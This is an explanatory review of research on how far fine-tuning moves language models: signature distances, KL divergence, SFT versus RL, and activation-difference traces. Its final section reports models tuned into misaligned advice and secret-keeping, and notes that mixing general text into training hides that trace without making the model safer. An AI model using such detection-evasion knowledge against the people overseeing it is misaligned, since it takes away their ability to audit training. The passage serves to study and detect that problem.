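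Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, use repetition in this way to compare servers that run the same model. They measure total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems assign to any event. They first estimate the distance between a server and an independent copy of itself, which they call the self-noise floor. As the number of repetitions grew, the estimated distance between two servers fell along with this floor when they turned out to be running the same underlying code, but levelled off above zero when they used different code for the same calculation.

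Price and colleagues also show that lowering the temperature to 0 may not bring the noise floor to zero. They sent identical text repeatedly to five Qwen models and recorded the returned probabilities. With one common routine for computing attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), the probabilities varied even when the server handled nothing else. With two other routines, they varied only when the server processed the query together with other requests. A tiny difference in probability can change which token is most likely, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

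### What a distance of 0.69 means

Whether a floor near 0.69 is plausible depends on the scale of the distances. A convenient way to check this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − c).

Suppose that RepTrace uses full embeddings, as in the pseudocode of Wu and colleagues, that each has length 1 and that the projection preserves distances. If c̄ is the average similarity between the original and tuned models' answers to the same prompt, then

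600 × 2(1 − c̄) = 0.69²,

so c̄ = 0.9996. That is much too high for sampled answers. If two differently worded answers had a similarity of 0.9, each such pair would add 0.2 to the squared distance, and a total of 0.69² = 0.48 would leave room for only two or three of them. The other 597 or so answers would have to be practically identical, even though two different models wrote them at random.

Some step must therefore make the distances smaller, and the pseudocode doesn't include it. The projection probably isn't that step. Wu and colleagues draw the matrix entries from a normal distribution N(0, 1/√L), with L = 128. If 1/√L is the standard deviation, the projection preserves distances on average. If it is the variance, as the notation usually means, the projection makes distances about 3.4 times larger, and the answers would have to be even more alike.

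The software released by Wu and colleagues suggests a better explanation. Version 1.0.2 keeps only the first 64 numbers of each embedding and, by default, doesn't rescale them. The default encoder produces 4,096 numbers. If they all contribute equally to the vector's length, the first 64 have a combined length of only 1/8 of the full vector's length, and squared distances shrink by a factor of 64. The average similarity after ten examples would then be 0.975, which is reasonable for two versions of the same answer. It would be closer to 1 if the encoder concentrates more information in the first few numbers, as some encoders do.

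A third possibility is that an earlier version of the pipeline rescaled the whole joined vector, or the finished signature, to length 1. A distance of 0.69 would then mean that the answers were much less similar.

| Assumption | Average similarity at 0.69 | Average similarity at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Full embeddings of length 1, as in the pseudocode | 0.9996 | 0.9995 |
| First 64 numbers, not rescaled | 0.975 | 0.966 |
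| Whole vector rescaled to length 1 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The documentation doesn't make clear which assumption applies to the published distances. Version 1.0.2 uses a projection that preserves distances on average and doesn't rescale the finished signature, which matches the second row. But its signatures are incompatible with those of the former public pipeline. Wu and colleagues say that the current version doesn't fit a separate scaling step to each model, use a separate projection for each prompt or shorten the joined vector. They don't say whether the former pipeline did these things, but it may have.

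In version 0.2.3, Wu and colleagues also let users replace the random projection with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation in a set of data. Version 1.0.2 rejects PCA fitted to one model at a time, because each signature would then have its own coordinate system and distances between signatures would be meaningless.

The published distances may be older than all of these versions. The package was first released on 10 February 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the index that distributes it, and both distances appear in the version of the paper Wu and colleagues submitted for review. Someone who repeats the experiment with the current software shouldn't expect to get 0.69, and a different result wouldn't by itself count against the original.

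How much the noise floor matters depends on the scale. Under the second assumption, an unchanged model whose repeated answers had an average similarity of 0.975 would show a distance of 0.69 without any training. An average of 0.98 would give 0.61, and 0.99 would give 0.43. Llama3-8B-Instruct may well vary that much in answers of several sentences at a temperature of 0.7, so a floor between 0.4 and 0.7 is realistic. Under the third assumption, an average similarity of 0.975 gives a floor of only 0.22, and most of the distance after ten examples would come from training.

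### What a preserved pattern can show

Sampling noise does less to undermine the second conclusion of Wu and colleagues, that the signature's overall pattern stays stable. Noise makes two signatures look more different than they are, so the true shift after 10,000 examples is probably smaller than 0.80. The weak point is inferring from a stable pattern that traits survive.

The pattern contains little information about stability beyond the distance itself. For two signatures of the same length R at distance d, the cosine similarity is

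1 − d²/(2R²).

With the first 64 numbers of each embedding and no rescaling, the signature's length R is about 3.1, so a distance of 0.80 gives a similarity of 0.966. A typical number in the signature would be about 0.27 in size and change by about 0.07, so the two pictures would look much alike. If the signatures had length 1, the similarity would be only 0.68 and the differences would be easy to see. Wu and colleagues describe "minor variation", which fits a length of 3.1 better and is modest evidence for that scale. In either case, the distance and the length are enough to predict how similar the pictures would look.

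Very different changes in behaviour can also produce the same distance. On the 64-number scale, slightly rewording all 600 answers, to a similarity of 0.975, gives a distance of 0.69. Replacing about 15 answers with completely unrelated text and leaving the other 585 unchanged gives the same result. The projection would spread the second change across the whole signature, and the pattern would look just as well preserved, even if those 15 answers were the only ones that depended on some trait and that trait was now gone.

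Some traits barely affect the signature. The six test sets aren't designed to elicit refusals, so a model could stop refusing dangerous requests and keep almost the same signature. Few of the prompts call for a long mathematical solution either, so the experiment mainly measures the side effects of maths training on other kinds of answer, and provides little evidence of how much the model changed on the task it was trained for.

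The slides' claim that maths training shifts particular dimensions has a related problem. In any fine-tuning run, about six of the 128 dimensions will by chance shift more than twice as far as is typical, and the largest shift will be nearly three times the typical one, so a few dimensions would also stand out after training on recipes.

It would be more interesting if two separate maths runs moved the same dimensions in the same direction. Wu and colleagues name two maths datasets on that slide, OpenMathInstruct and NVIDIA Math. Agreement between runs on these datasets could mean that both change the answers in a similar way, but it wouldn't show that those dimensions encode mathematics.

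But two runs can also seem to agree because the investigator subtracted the same extraction of the starting model from both tuned signatures, which puts the same error in both differences. Even if training had no effect, the two difference vectors would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.5, and the same dimensions would seem to respond in both runs. Using a fresh extraction of the starting model for each comparison removes this shared error. A third run on an unrelated subject would then show whether any remaining agreement is specific to maths.

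There is a good case for a weaker version of the second conclusion. A trait that affects nearly every answer can't change much without moving the signature a long way. If the tuned model had begun to answer every question in another language, or to set out every reply as a numbered proof, the average similarity between its answers and the original's would probably have fallen well below 0.966. So if the 64-number scale is right, the experiment is decent evidence that 10,000 maths examples left the general character of the model's answers to ordinary questions intact. That is a good deal of what people mean when they say a tuned model resembles the original.

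Results from two other models also suggest that signatures keep a trace of a model's origin, though neither result identifies a parent with certainty. Wu and colleagues mapped all 305 signatures in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Vicuna-7b-v1.1, a chat model described only as coming from Llama, appeared among the Llama base models. Microsoft's Orca-2-13b, whose description is similarly vague, appeared among the Llama chat models.

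In Wu and colleagues' family tree, however, the base version of Llama 3 8B sits near Llama 2 7B, another base model, while Llama3-8B-Instruct sits near the Llama 2 chat models. The developer's post-training therefore appears to have moved the model's signature far enough from its base model's to group it with models that had similar training. Telling inherited traits from taught ones requires tuning different starting models on the same data, and they tuned only one starting model.

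### Controls for a repeat of the experiment

A better version of this experiment would begin by extracting the starting model's signature at least five times, which gives ten pairwise distances and a usable estimate of the floor. The software saves answers and can reuse them when the settings match, so a second extraction may read the first one's answers and give a distance of exactly 0. Deleting the saved answers before each repeat prevents this. The random seed should stay fixed, because changing it would also change the prompts and the projection.

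Fine-tuning may make a model's answers more or less variable, so each tuned model needs repeat extractions too. The quantity to subtract from the squared distance is the average of the two models' squared floors. If tuning made the answers much more uniform, subtracting only the starting model's squared floor would make the shift look too small, or even give a negative squared distance.

With two independent extractions of each model, there is a way to avoid the subtraction. Call them s₁ and s₂ for the starting model and t₁ and t₂ for the tuned one. The expected value of the dot product

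(s₁ − t₁) · (s₂ − t₂)

is exactly true², because the errors in the first bracket are independent of those in the second. The result can be slightly negative when the true shift is close to zero, and averages over several runs should include those negative values.

A run with a learning rate close to zero tests the rest of the procedure. The training script, saving, reloading and prompts stay the same, but the model's weights hardly change, so its distance from the starting model should match the floor. If the distance is larger, something other than learning is responsible, such as a change in numerical precision or in the chat template. The script might also alter the end-of-answer marker, making the model stop immediately. The current software records an empty answer as 64 zeros, which would look like a large change in behaviour.

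At each data size, the experiment needs several runs with different random seeds and different subsets of the data. Five runs at each of four sizes would make 20 tuned models. If each distance had a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, as it might from sampling alone, a difference of 0.11 between two group averages would be more than four standard errors. Training would add more variation, and with only ten examples this could easily exceed the variation from sampling. The experimenter would also have to decide in advance whether to keep the number of passes through the data equal across sizes, keep the number of training steps equal, or do both in separate runs.

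Unrelated models provide the upper reference. Suppose Llama3-8B-Instruct is 2.4 away from instruct models by other developers, on a scale where the floor is 0.50. After correction for noise, the shift of 0.62 from 10,000 examples is about 27% of the distance to an unrelated model. If unrelated models were only 1.0 away, the same shift would be 72% of the distance, and it would be hard to call the signature "largely intact". The distance to a close relative, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the next version from the same developer, would show how a small maths run compares with an ordinary update.

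The last control is split-half reliability, which tests whether the ranking of the tuned models depends on which prompts happened to be in the set. Divide the 600 prompts at random into two halves of 300. On each half, measure how far every tuned model is from the starting model, and then calculate the correlation r between the two lists of distances. This has to use the joined embeddings, because the projection mixes the two halves together. The full set is longer and therefore more reliable than either half. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability as

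2r / (1 + r),

so a correlation of 0.60 between halves means a reliability of 0.75 for all 600 prompts.

For a prompt set k times as long, the formula gives a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between two sets of 200 prompts, which would imply a reliability of about 0.91 with 600. The 0.78 correlation probably comes mostly from pairs of unrelated models. Reliability depends on how much the true distances vary, so it could be far lower for 20 versions of one model whose distances all lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

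Reliability also limits how strongly the shift can correlate with anything else. For example, noise in measuring either the shift or the loss of instruction-following ability weakens the correlation between them. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates the correlation without noise by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the measured correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.60, the corrected value is 0.67. With only 20 models, all three inputs are uncertain and the corrected correlation can even exceed 1, so it should appear next to the uncorrected one.

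## How the shift grows with data across many models

Wu and colleagues tuned one model four times, while Harada and colleagues launched 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 finished. Harada and colleagues used 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten English datasets covering general instructions, coding, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. Four of the models had English as their main language, four had Chinese and four had Japanese. They tuned each model on 1,000 examples from each dataset, once with full-parameter tuning and once with LoRA. They also trained three models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLM-jp-3-7B) on 20,000 examples. They then compared 757 tuned models by placing them on a single map, using log-likelihood vectors instead of written answers.

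### Log-likelihood vectors and KL divergence

The method comes from Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*. They gave every model the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text and computer code. The model writes nothing. It reads a passage x and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to one number:

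ℓ(x) = Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens).

Computing the vector for a 7-billion-parameter model over 10,000 passages takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The vector has one number for each whole passage, so models that split text into different tokens can still be compared.

Distances between these vectors approximate KL divergence. For two models p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x)/q(x)],

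where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the models are identical. Otherwise it is the average extra length of a message when someone encodes text from p with a code designed for q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so Oyama and colleagues use the approximation

2 · KL(p, q) ≈ Var[ℓ_p(x) − ℓ_q(x)],

where the variance is across the fixed passages. To see why a variance appears, write d(x) for ℓ_p(x) − ℓ_q(x). The probabilities of q sum to 1, so the average of e^(−d) over texts from p is also 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2, and the average of d must therefore be about half the average of d². The average of d is the KL divergence, and the average of d² is nearly the variance.

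Suppose a starting model gives three passages log-probabilities of −100, −120 and −80, and the tuned model gives them −102, −119 and −83. The differences are 2, −1 and 3. Their variance is 2.9, and the estimated divergence is half that, about 1.4 nats per passage.

This measure doesn't use sampled answers, so it avoids the noise they introduce. Among the 1,018 models that Oyama and colleagues mapped, the nearest neighbour of Llama-3-8B was, judging by its name, another upload of the same model. Its divergence was 0.003 nats per passage, against 7.0 for the nearest tuned version. Divergence behaves like a squared distance, so taking square roots puts the tuned version nearly 50 times as far away as the apparent copy. The choice of passages adds some error, but probably not much if they come from the same collection. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler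 Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, replaced all 10,000 passages with new ones from the Pile, and the new divergences between saved versions of one model had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

The drawback is that the vector doesn't measure how a model behaves when it generates text. A tuned model may refuse a request, answer in one line or fail to stop, and these behaviours need not affect the probability it assigns to a passage from the Pile.

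The variance is also unaffected by any change that is the same for every passage. If tuning made all 10,000 passages a thousand times less likely, the measured distance would be 0, although the divergence from the starting model would be about 6.9 nats. The lost probability would have gone to other kinds of text, such as chat replies, as might happen in instruction tuning. Also comparing the two models' average log-likelihoods would reveal this change. Harada and colleagues used questions from 13 test tasks instead of the Pile, so their vectors are closer to an assistant's normal work, but they also leave out the model's own answers.

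### The usual size of a fine-tuning shift

Kishino and colleagues used the same passages to measure the divergence between many kinds of model pairs, then divided by the passages' length to get bits per byte of text.

| Models compared | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Versions 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| One small model pretrained with different random seeds | 0.12 |
| A fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.40 |
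| A model before and after rounding to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models of one type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

Fine-tuned models therefore usually stay much closer to their parents than to unrelated models. The contrast is weaker in plain, unsquared distance, where the ratio is √(0.40/2.2), or 0.43. The 66 fine-tuned pairs came from Hugging Face, with no control over the amount of training. Their mean was 1.5, so a few had moved very far.

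The figure for 8-bit rounding matters for the LLM DNA experiment because Wu and colleagues rounded their 8-billion-parameter models. Rounding only one of two models could add as much divergence as a typical fine-tuning run. Rounding both adds less because similar models shift in similar directions. Among seven Llama 3 models, the average cosine similarity between these shifts was 0.91. Two shifts of the median size with that similarity would produce a divergence of 2 × 0.44 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.08.

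The table is more reliable as a ranking than as a set of literal code lengths. Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the passages, the shortest average code that any model could give them, at about 0.71 bits per byte. An extra 0.40 would make a tuned model's code more than 50% longer, which would be severe damage for an ordinary fine-tuning run. The approximation also requires small differences between models, but 0.40 bits per byte amounts to about 23 nats on a typical passage, a factor of around ten billion in probability.

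### The map of 757 models

Harada and colleagues used t-SNE to reduce their vectors of 1,950 numbers to two dimensions. The tuned models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training dataset. This is the most reliable result on the map, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than other structure and the ranking by Kishino and colleagues is consistent with it. With these amounts of data, a tuned model's probabilities depended far more on its base model than on the choice of dataset.

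The result for dataset size is much weaker. On the map of tuned models, those tuned on 20,000 examples lay slightly further from the other tuned models than those tuned on 1,000 did, and they had no consistent advantage in test scores. The map doesn't show how far each model moved from its starting model. The larger runs also came from only three base models and used a constant learning rate, while the ordinary runs on 1,000 examples used one that fell during training. A direct test would measure the distance between the original vectors of each starting model and its tuned versions, using only the constant-rate runs.

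Harada and colleagues plotted the positions of the same three base models after each of ten passes through the data (epochs). The paths spiralled towards a common region for every dataset, which they interpret as a shared direction of instruction following. This is plausible because every dataset teaches the model to answer in the same question-and-answer layout. But the spirals themselves may come from the plotting method. Kishino and colleagues attribute a spiral in their t-SNE plot of one model's pretraining mainly to that method, because its period grew when they changed the setting for neighbourhood size. If the paths really converge, runs on different datasets should be closer together in the full 1,950 dimensions after the tenth pass than after the first.

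LoRA models nearly overlapped with fully tuned ones and lay only slightly further out. The training settings may explain this. Harada and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for full tuning and 0.000002 for LoRA. They also used a batch four times as large for LoRA, so 1,000 examples gave it about 80 steps, compared with about 310 for full tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, some 33 times the best rate for full tuning. Harada and colleagues' LoRA rate was 500 times lower than that best LoRA rate. Because a model's position on the map depends almost entirely on its base model, a LoRA run that changed very little would still fall in the right group.

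Better-tuned comparisons suggest that LoRA and full tuning have similar effects. O'Neill and colleagues measured loss on held-out examples, which is the average −log probability of the correct answer tokens. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full tuning. Both methods also reduced scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, by similar amounts. Neither loss nor IFEval measures signature distance, and the weights can still differ in the ways that Shuttleworth and colleagues describe.

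### Where the weights change

Harada and colleagues found the largest weight changes in the upper layers, nearest the output, but weight change correlated most strongly with improvement in test scores about 60% of the way through the network. The changes were also most similar across base models in these middle layers. A single figure for total weight change would therefore mostly reflect change in the upper layers, where it was less closely tied to improvement.

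The activations began to differ at about the same depth. The group gave 110 models (10 base models and 100 tuned on 1,000 examples) nearly 10,000 training prompts and recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. They then estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them. Tuning made little difference in the lower half of the network, but from about 60% of the way through to the output, the tuned models' activations had a higher dimension. This held for every base model except Yi1.5-9B. The activations also formed fewer clusters after tuning, so the models merged some groups of prompts while spreading out the points within each group.

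Harada and colleagues suggest updating only the middle layers, or monitoring them more closely. The correlation doesn't show that changes there cause the improvement, because a dataset that suits a model may both raise its scores and alter its middle layers. A more direct test would be to restore those layers to their original values and check whether the improvement disappears.

Weights can also keep moving after behaviour has nearly settled. Kishino and colleagues followed five models in the Pythia series over 10,000 steps late in pretraining. The squared distance in weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance between log-likelihood vectors grew as the number of steps raised to a power of 0.15 to 0.33. At a power of 0.2, taking ten times as many steps multiplies the squared distance in weights by about 10 and the squared distance between log-likelihood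 vectors by only about 1.6. The data stay much the same throughout pretraining, so these exponents may not apply to a model that has just started training on a new kind of data.

### Examples, passes and steps

More examples usually mean more training steps. With Harada and colleagues' settings for full fine-tuning, ten passes through 20,000 examples take 6,250 steps, 20 times as many as ten passes through 1,000 examples.

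Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the effect of more examples from that of more training steps. They tuned base models on long worked solutions, one example per step, and kept the number of steps fixed while varying how many different examples they used and how often they repeated each one. The table shows their results for Olmo3-7B after 51,200 steps. Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and the last column gives the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranked as most likely.

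| Examples | Passes | Accuracy | Training tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 100% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 100% |

With the same number of training steps, models trained on 400 examples reached more than twice the accuracy of models trained on 51,200. Much of the difference arose because models trained for one pass completed only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, while those trained for 32 passes completed about 89%. A signature computed from long answers would surely reflect this, showing a larger change from fewer examples. However, Kopiczko and colleagues don't measure signature distances, and the answers in their study run to thousands of tokens, so repetition may matter less for short ones.

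The experiments by O'Neill and colleagues seem to support the opposite advice. They tuned models on four business tasks, and with 5,000 examples the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose. For the same total number of examples seen, using new examples instead of repeating old ones (for instance, 10,000 examples once instead of 5,000 twice) lowered this loss by 16% on average. But held-out loss was a poor guide to task performance in both studies. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw it rise while accuracy improved, and in O'Neill and colleagues' runs the score on the business task held steady or improved through eight passes.

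The two studies differ more on how much repetition harms a model's other abilities. For Qwen3-8B on the customer-support task, O'Neill and colleagues found that the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes of full tuning to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, the test of exam knowledge, fell less when they repeated 200 examples than when they used more examples for the same number of steps. Both results can be true, because going from two passes to eight quadrupled the number of steps in the first comparison. Training may also weaken instruction-following while leaving exam knowledge intact.

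Datasets with the same number of examples can provide different amounts of training because examples vary in length. Across the datasets that Harada and colleagues used, the average example ranged from 22 to 397 words. O'Neill and colleagues' four datasets differed by a factor of about 20 in answer tokens per example. A study of data size should therefore report the number of tokens as well as the number of examples.

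### Learning rate and perplexity

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, so it can change the size of a shift even when the data stays the same. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that low rates during fine-tuning tend to preserve the base model's features and abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) warns that a small fixed rate can severely reduce what the model learns about the new task. A run that stays close to its starting model may therefore have learned little about the new task.

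The learning-rate schedule also matters. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes on the customer-support data, once with a falling rate and once with a constant one. The held-out losses were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.13, but the model scored 0.39 on IFEval with the falling rate and 0.15 with the constant one, though neither run was meant to change the trait that IFEval measures. The gap is large, but this is a single pair of runs.

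The content of the data may matter through its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log probability per token, so a perplexity of 8 matches the uncertainty of choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Harada and colleagues found that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model generally led to larger improvements in test scores. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the test had a correlation of only 0.11 with improvement, which was not statistically significant.

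That is evidence about how much a model improves, not how far it moves. A low-perplexity dataset might help a model while moving it very little, by making it use the right format for what it already knows. O'Neill and colleagues also looked at a different outcome, final loss. They found that the starting model's loss on the training answers, which is the logarithm of their perplexity, explained 1% to 2% of the variation, while the number of answer tokens explained about 60%. That comparison covers only four datasets, so it is weak evidence.

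A good test would fine-tune several copies of one model on the same questions and correct answers, but vary how probable the wording is under the original model. Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning come close to this.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL and with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models had usually kept more of their earlier abilities and had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

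The difference between RL and SFT also appeared in the models' activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. Shenfeld and colleagues scored how well two models agree on which paragraphs have similar activations, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement with the starting model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

RL might move a model less than SFT does, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in wording A 60% of the time, the same answer in wording B 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. RL that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong one and keep the ratio of A to B, giving 67% and 33%. The divergence KL(new, old) is then log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. SFT on examples that all use wording B pushes the model towards using B every time, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Both models are now always right,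 but the SFT model has moved over ten times as far. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

Further experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a simple form of RL, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, behaved like full RL. A method that used other models' answers, including wrong ones to avoid, behaved like SFT. In their toy problem with images, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when they chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions.

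For the main comparison, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematical solutions for SFT and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. Part of the larger shift therefore probably came from learning another model's style. This fits the idea that training on surprising answers changes a model more, although the researchers didn't vary perplexity separately.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting after SFT than after RL. SFT minimises the divergence from the example answers to the model, and RL minimises a divergence in the opposite direction. In the paper's toy analysis, SFT can forget less if the starting distribution has a single peak, but RL preserves the original peaks better if there are several, which is probably closer to a language model's range of possible answers.

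A small divergence can also guarantee that a trait has changed little, as long as someone measures it on the right prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that for any score between 0 and 1,

|change in average score| ≤ average of √(2 · KL(tuned, starting)),

where the divergence is for whole answers to the test's own prompts. If it is 0.02 nats on every prompt, the score can change by at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 1 and rules out nothing. An answer of 200 tokens gets there with an average of just 0.0025 nats per token, so for long answers the guarantee will rarely help.

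### Whether there is a growth law

None of these experiments supports a general law for how a behavioural shift grows with data. Harada and colleagues compared only two dataset sizes, and many different curves can fit two points. O'Neill and colleagues used three, but measured loss on the training task rather than behavioural shift. Tripling the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, with little difference between models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. If loss follows a power law, the exponents are about 0.20 and 0.08, so even this simpler quantity has no common exponent. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has no single scaling law, because model size, data and the number of trainable parameters all matter separately.

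A rule that predicts distance from the number of examples alone would also predict the same distance for 400 examples seen once and 400 seen 128 times. Fitting a curve for one fixed training recipe is more realistic. O'Neill and colleagues cite about five sizes as the safe minimum for such fits, and Wu and colleagues have only four runs, which is too few even before allowing for noise.

Harada and colleagues saw only a slight difference on a t-SNE map between models trained on 1,000 and 20,000 examples, which counts against the idea that training moves a model like a random walk. In a random walk, squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 20,000 examples would move a model about 4.5 times as far as 1,000 with the same number of passes. Even a t-SNE map would probably have shown a difference that large.

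## What a small run adds to activations and behaviour

Activations can show what a model learned from fine-tuning, while a distance shows only how far the model moved. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves a trace in the activations, even when the tuned model processes unrelated text. The trace is so strong that another language model can usually name the subject from it without seeing the training data.

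### Decoding an activation difference

If the vector h(ℓ, j) is a model's activation at layer ℓ for the token in position j, the activation difference is

δ(ℓ, j) = h_tuned(ℓ, j) − h_start(ℓ, j).

Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus and recorded δ at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. They averaged δ over the texts to get one vector, δ̄, for each token position. Changes that depend on what a text is about mostly cancel out in the average, so δ̄ is mainly the shift that is present regardless of the text.

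Minder and colleagues used two existing techniques to turn δ̄ into words. The logit lens puts δ̄ through the model's last step, which normally converts the final activations into a score for every token. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ̄ into the model while it processes a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself. The model continues the pattern and so produces a word that matches the inserted vector. They also tested steering, adding a multiple of δ̄ to the activations at every position while the tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent.

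One of their models was a version of Qwen2.5 7B tuned on risky financial advice. Its activation difference on general web text decoded to words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". With the difference added back, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks. Across the groups of models, a grading model classed between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely Patchscope words as related to the training subject. Those percentages are for the best of the five positions, which favours the method, but decoding ordinary activations in the same way gave far fewer relevant words.

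The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five false facts, such as invented rules for baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Most of the 33 were tuned with LoRA. When Minder and colleagues repeated nine of the runs with full-parameter fine-tuning, the trace was slightly stronger.

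To test how informative the trace is, the researchers asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. In one condition it saw the decoded words and the steered answers, and in the other it saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. It could also ask both the starting model and the tuned one a limited number of further questions. A grading model then scored its conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified the rough subject and 4 or more meant it had identified specific details.

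| What GPT-5 had | Further questions | Rough subject or better | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage in finding the rough subject is convincing because it holds even when the side with the advantage asks no questions and the other asks 50. The thirtyfold advantage on details is much less certain, because 1% of five attempts on each of 33 models is only about two attempts. When GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, did the same job once, the two figures were 60% and 6%.

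Most of these runs were also not small. Each false-fact model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total. When Minder and colleagues used fewer documents for two of the facts on Qwen3 1.7B, the trace became weaker, but so did the model's acceptance of the false fact. A run of a few hundred examples may therefore leave a much fainter trace, so finding nothing in the activations doesn't show that no training took place.

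### Overfitting to a single subject

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes in every context, since the data has no examples on other topics that would penalise this.

They tested this by removing the difference. While the tuned model read a text, they replaced its activation h_tuned with

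h_tuned + P(h_start − h_tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖².

The matrix P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. The replacement resets that part to its value in the starting model and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. This made all three tuned models worse at predicting their own training data. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama, also got better at predicting general text, which is what we would expect if they had overfit. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on general text, but resetting unrelated directions harmed it about as much, so its result isn't evidence for or against overfitting.

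Mixing general web text into the training data also weakened the trace. Adding one web text for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The added text also made models absorb less of the false fact, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, which lost the trace with the smallest addition.

When Minder and colleagues retrained the bad-advice models with ordinary conversations mixed in, the trace weakened, but the models still gave misaligned answers to general questions only slightly less often. The subject of the advice affected this rate far more than the mixing did, with financial advice the worst and medical advice the mildest. So the strength of the trace is a poor measure of how much a trait has changed, and a developer could make a run harder to detect without making the model any safer.

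Minder and colleagues warn against treating narrowly tuned models as stand-ins for ordinary chat models, because they found almost no readable trace of chat tuning. They compared the base and chat versions of three models, and the words decoded from the differences were no more relevant than those decoded from ordinary activations. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. They used a public chat dataset because they didn't have the developers' training data, so they could have missed something. Three image-description models, tuned on food, medical or satellite pictures, showed a faint trace, weaker than in the narrowly tuned models but stronger than in the chat models, and it was sometimes enough to identify the task.

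The absence of a readable trace doesn't mean that chat tuning changes activations very little. For any set of texts,

average of ‖δ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average of ‖δ − δ̄‖².

The method decodes only δ̄. A run on varied data could push activations in one direction on recipes and another on legal questions, which would make the second term large and leave δ̄ close to zero.

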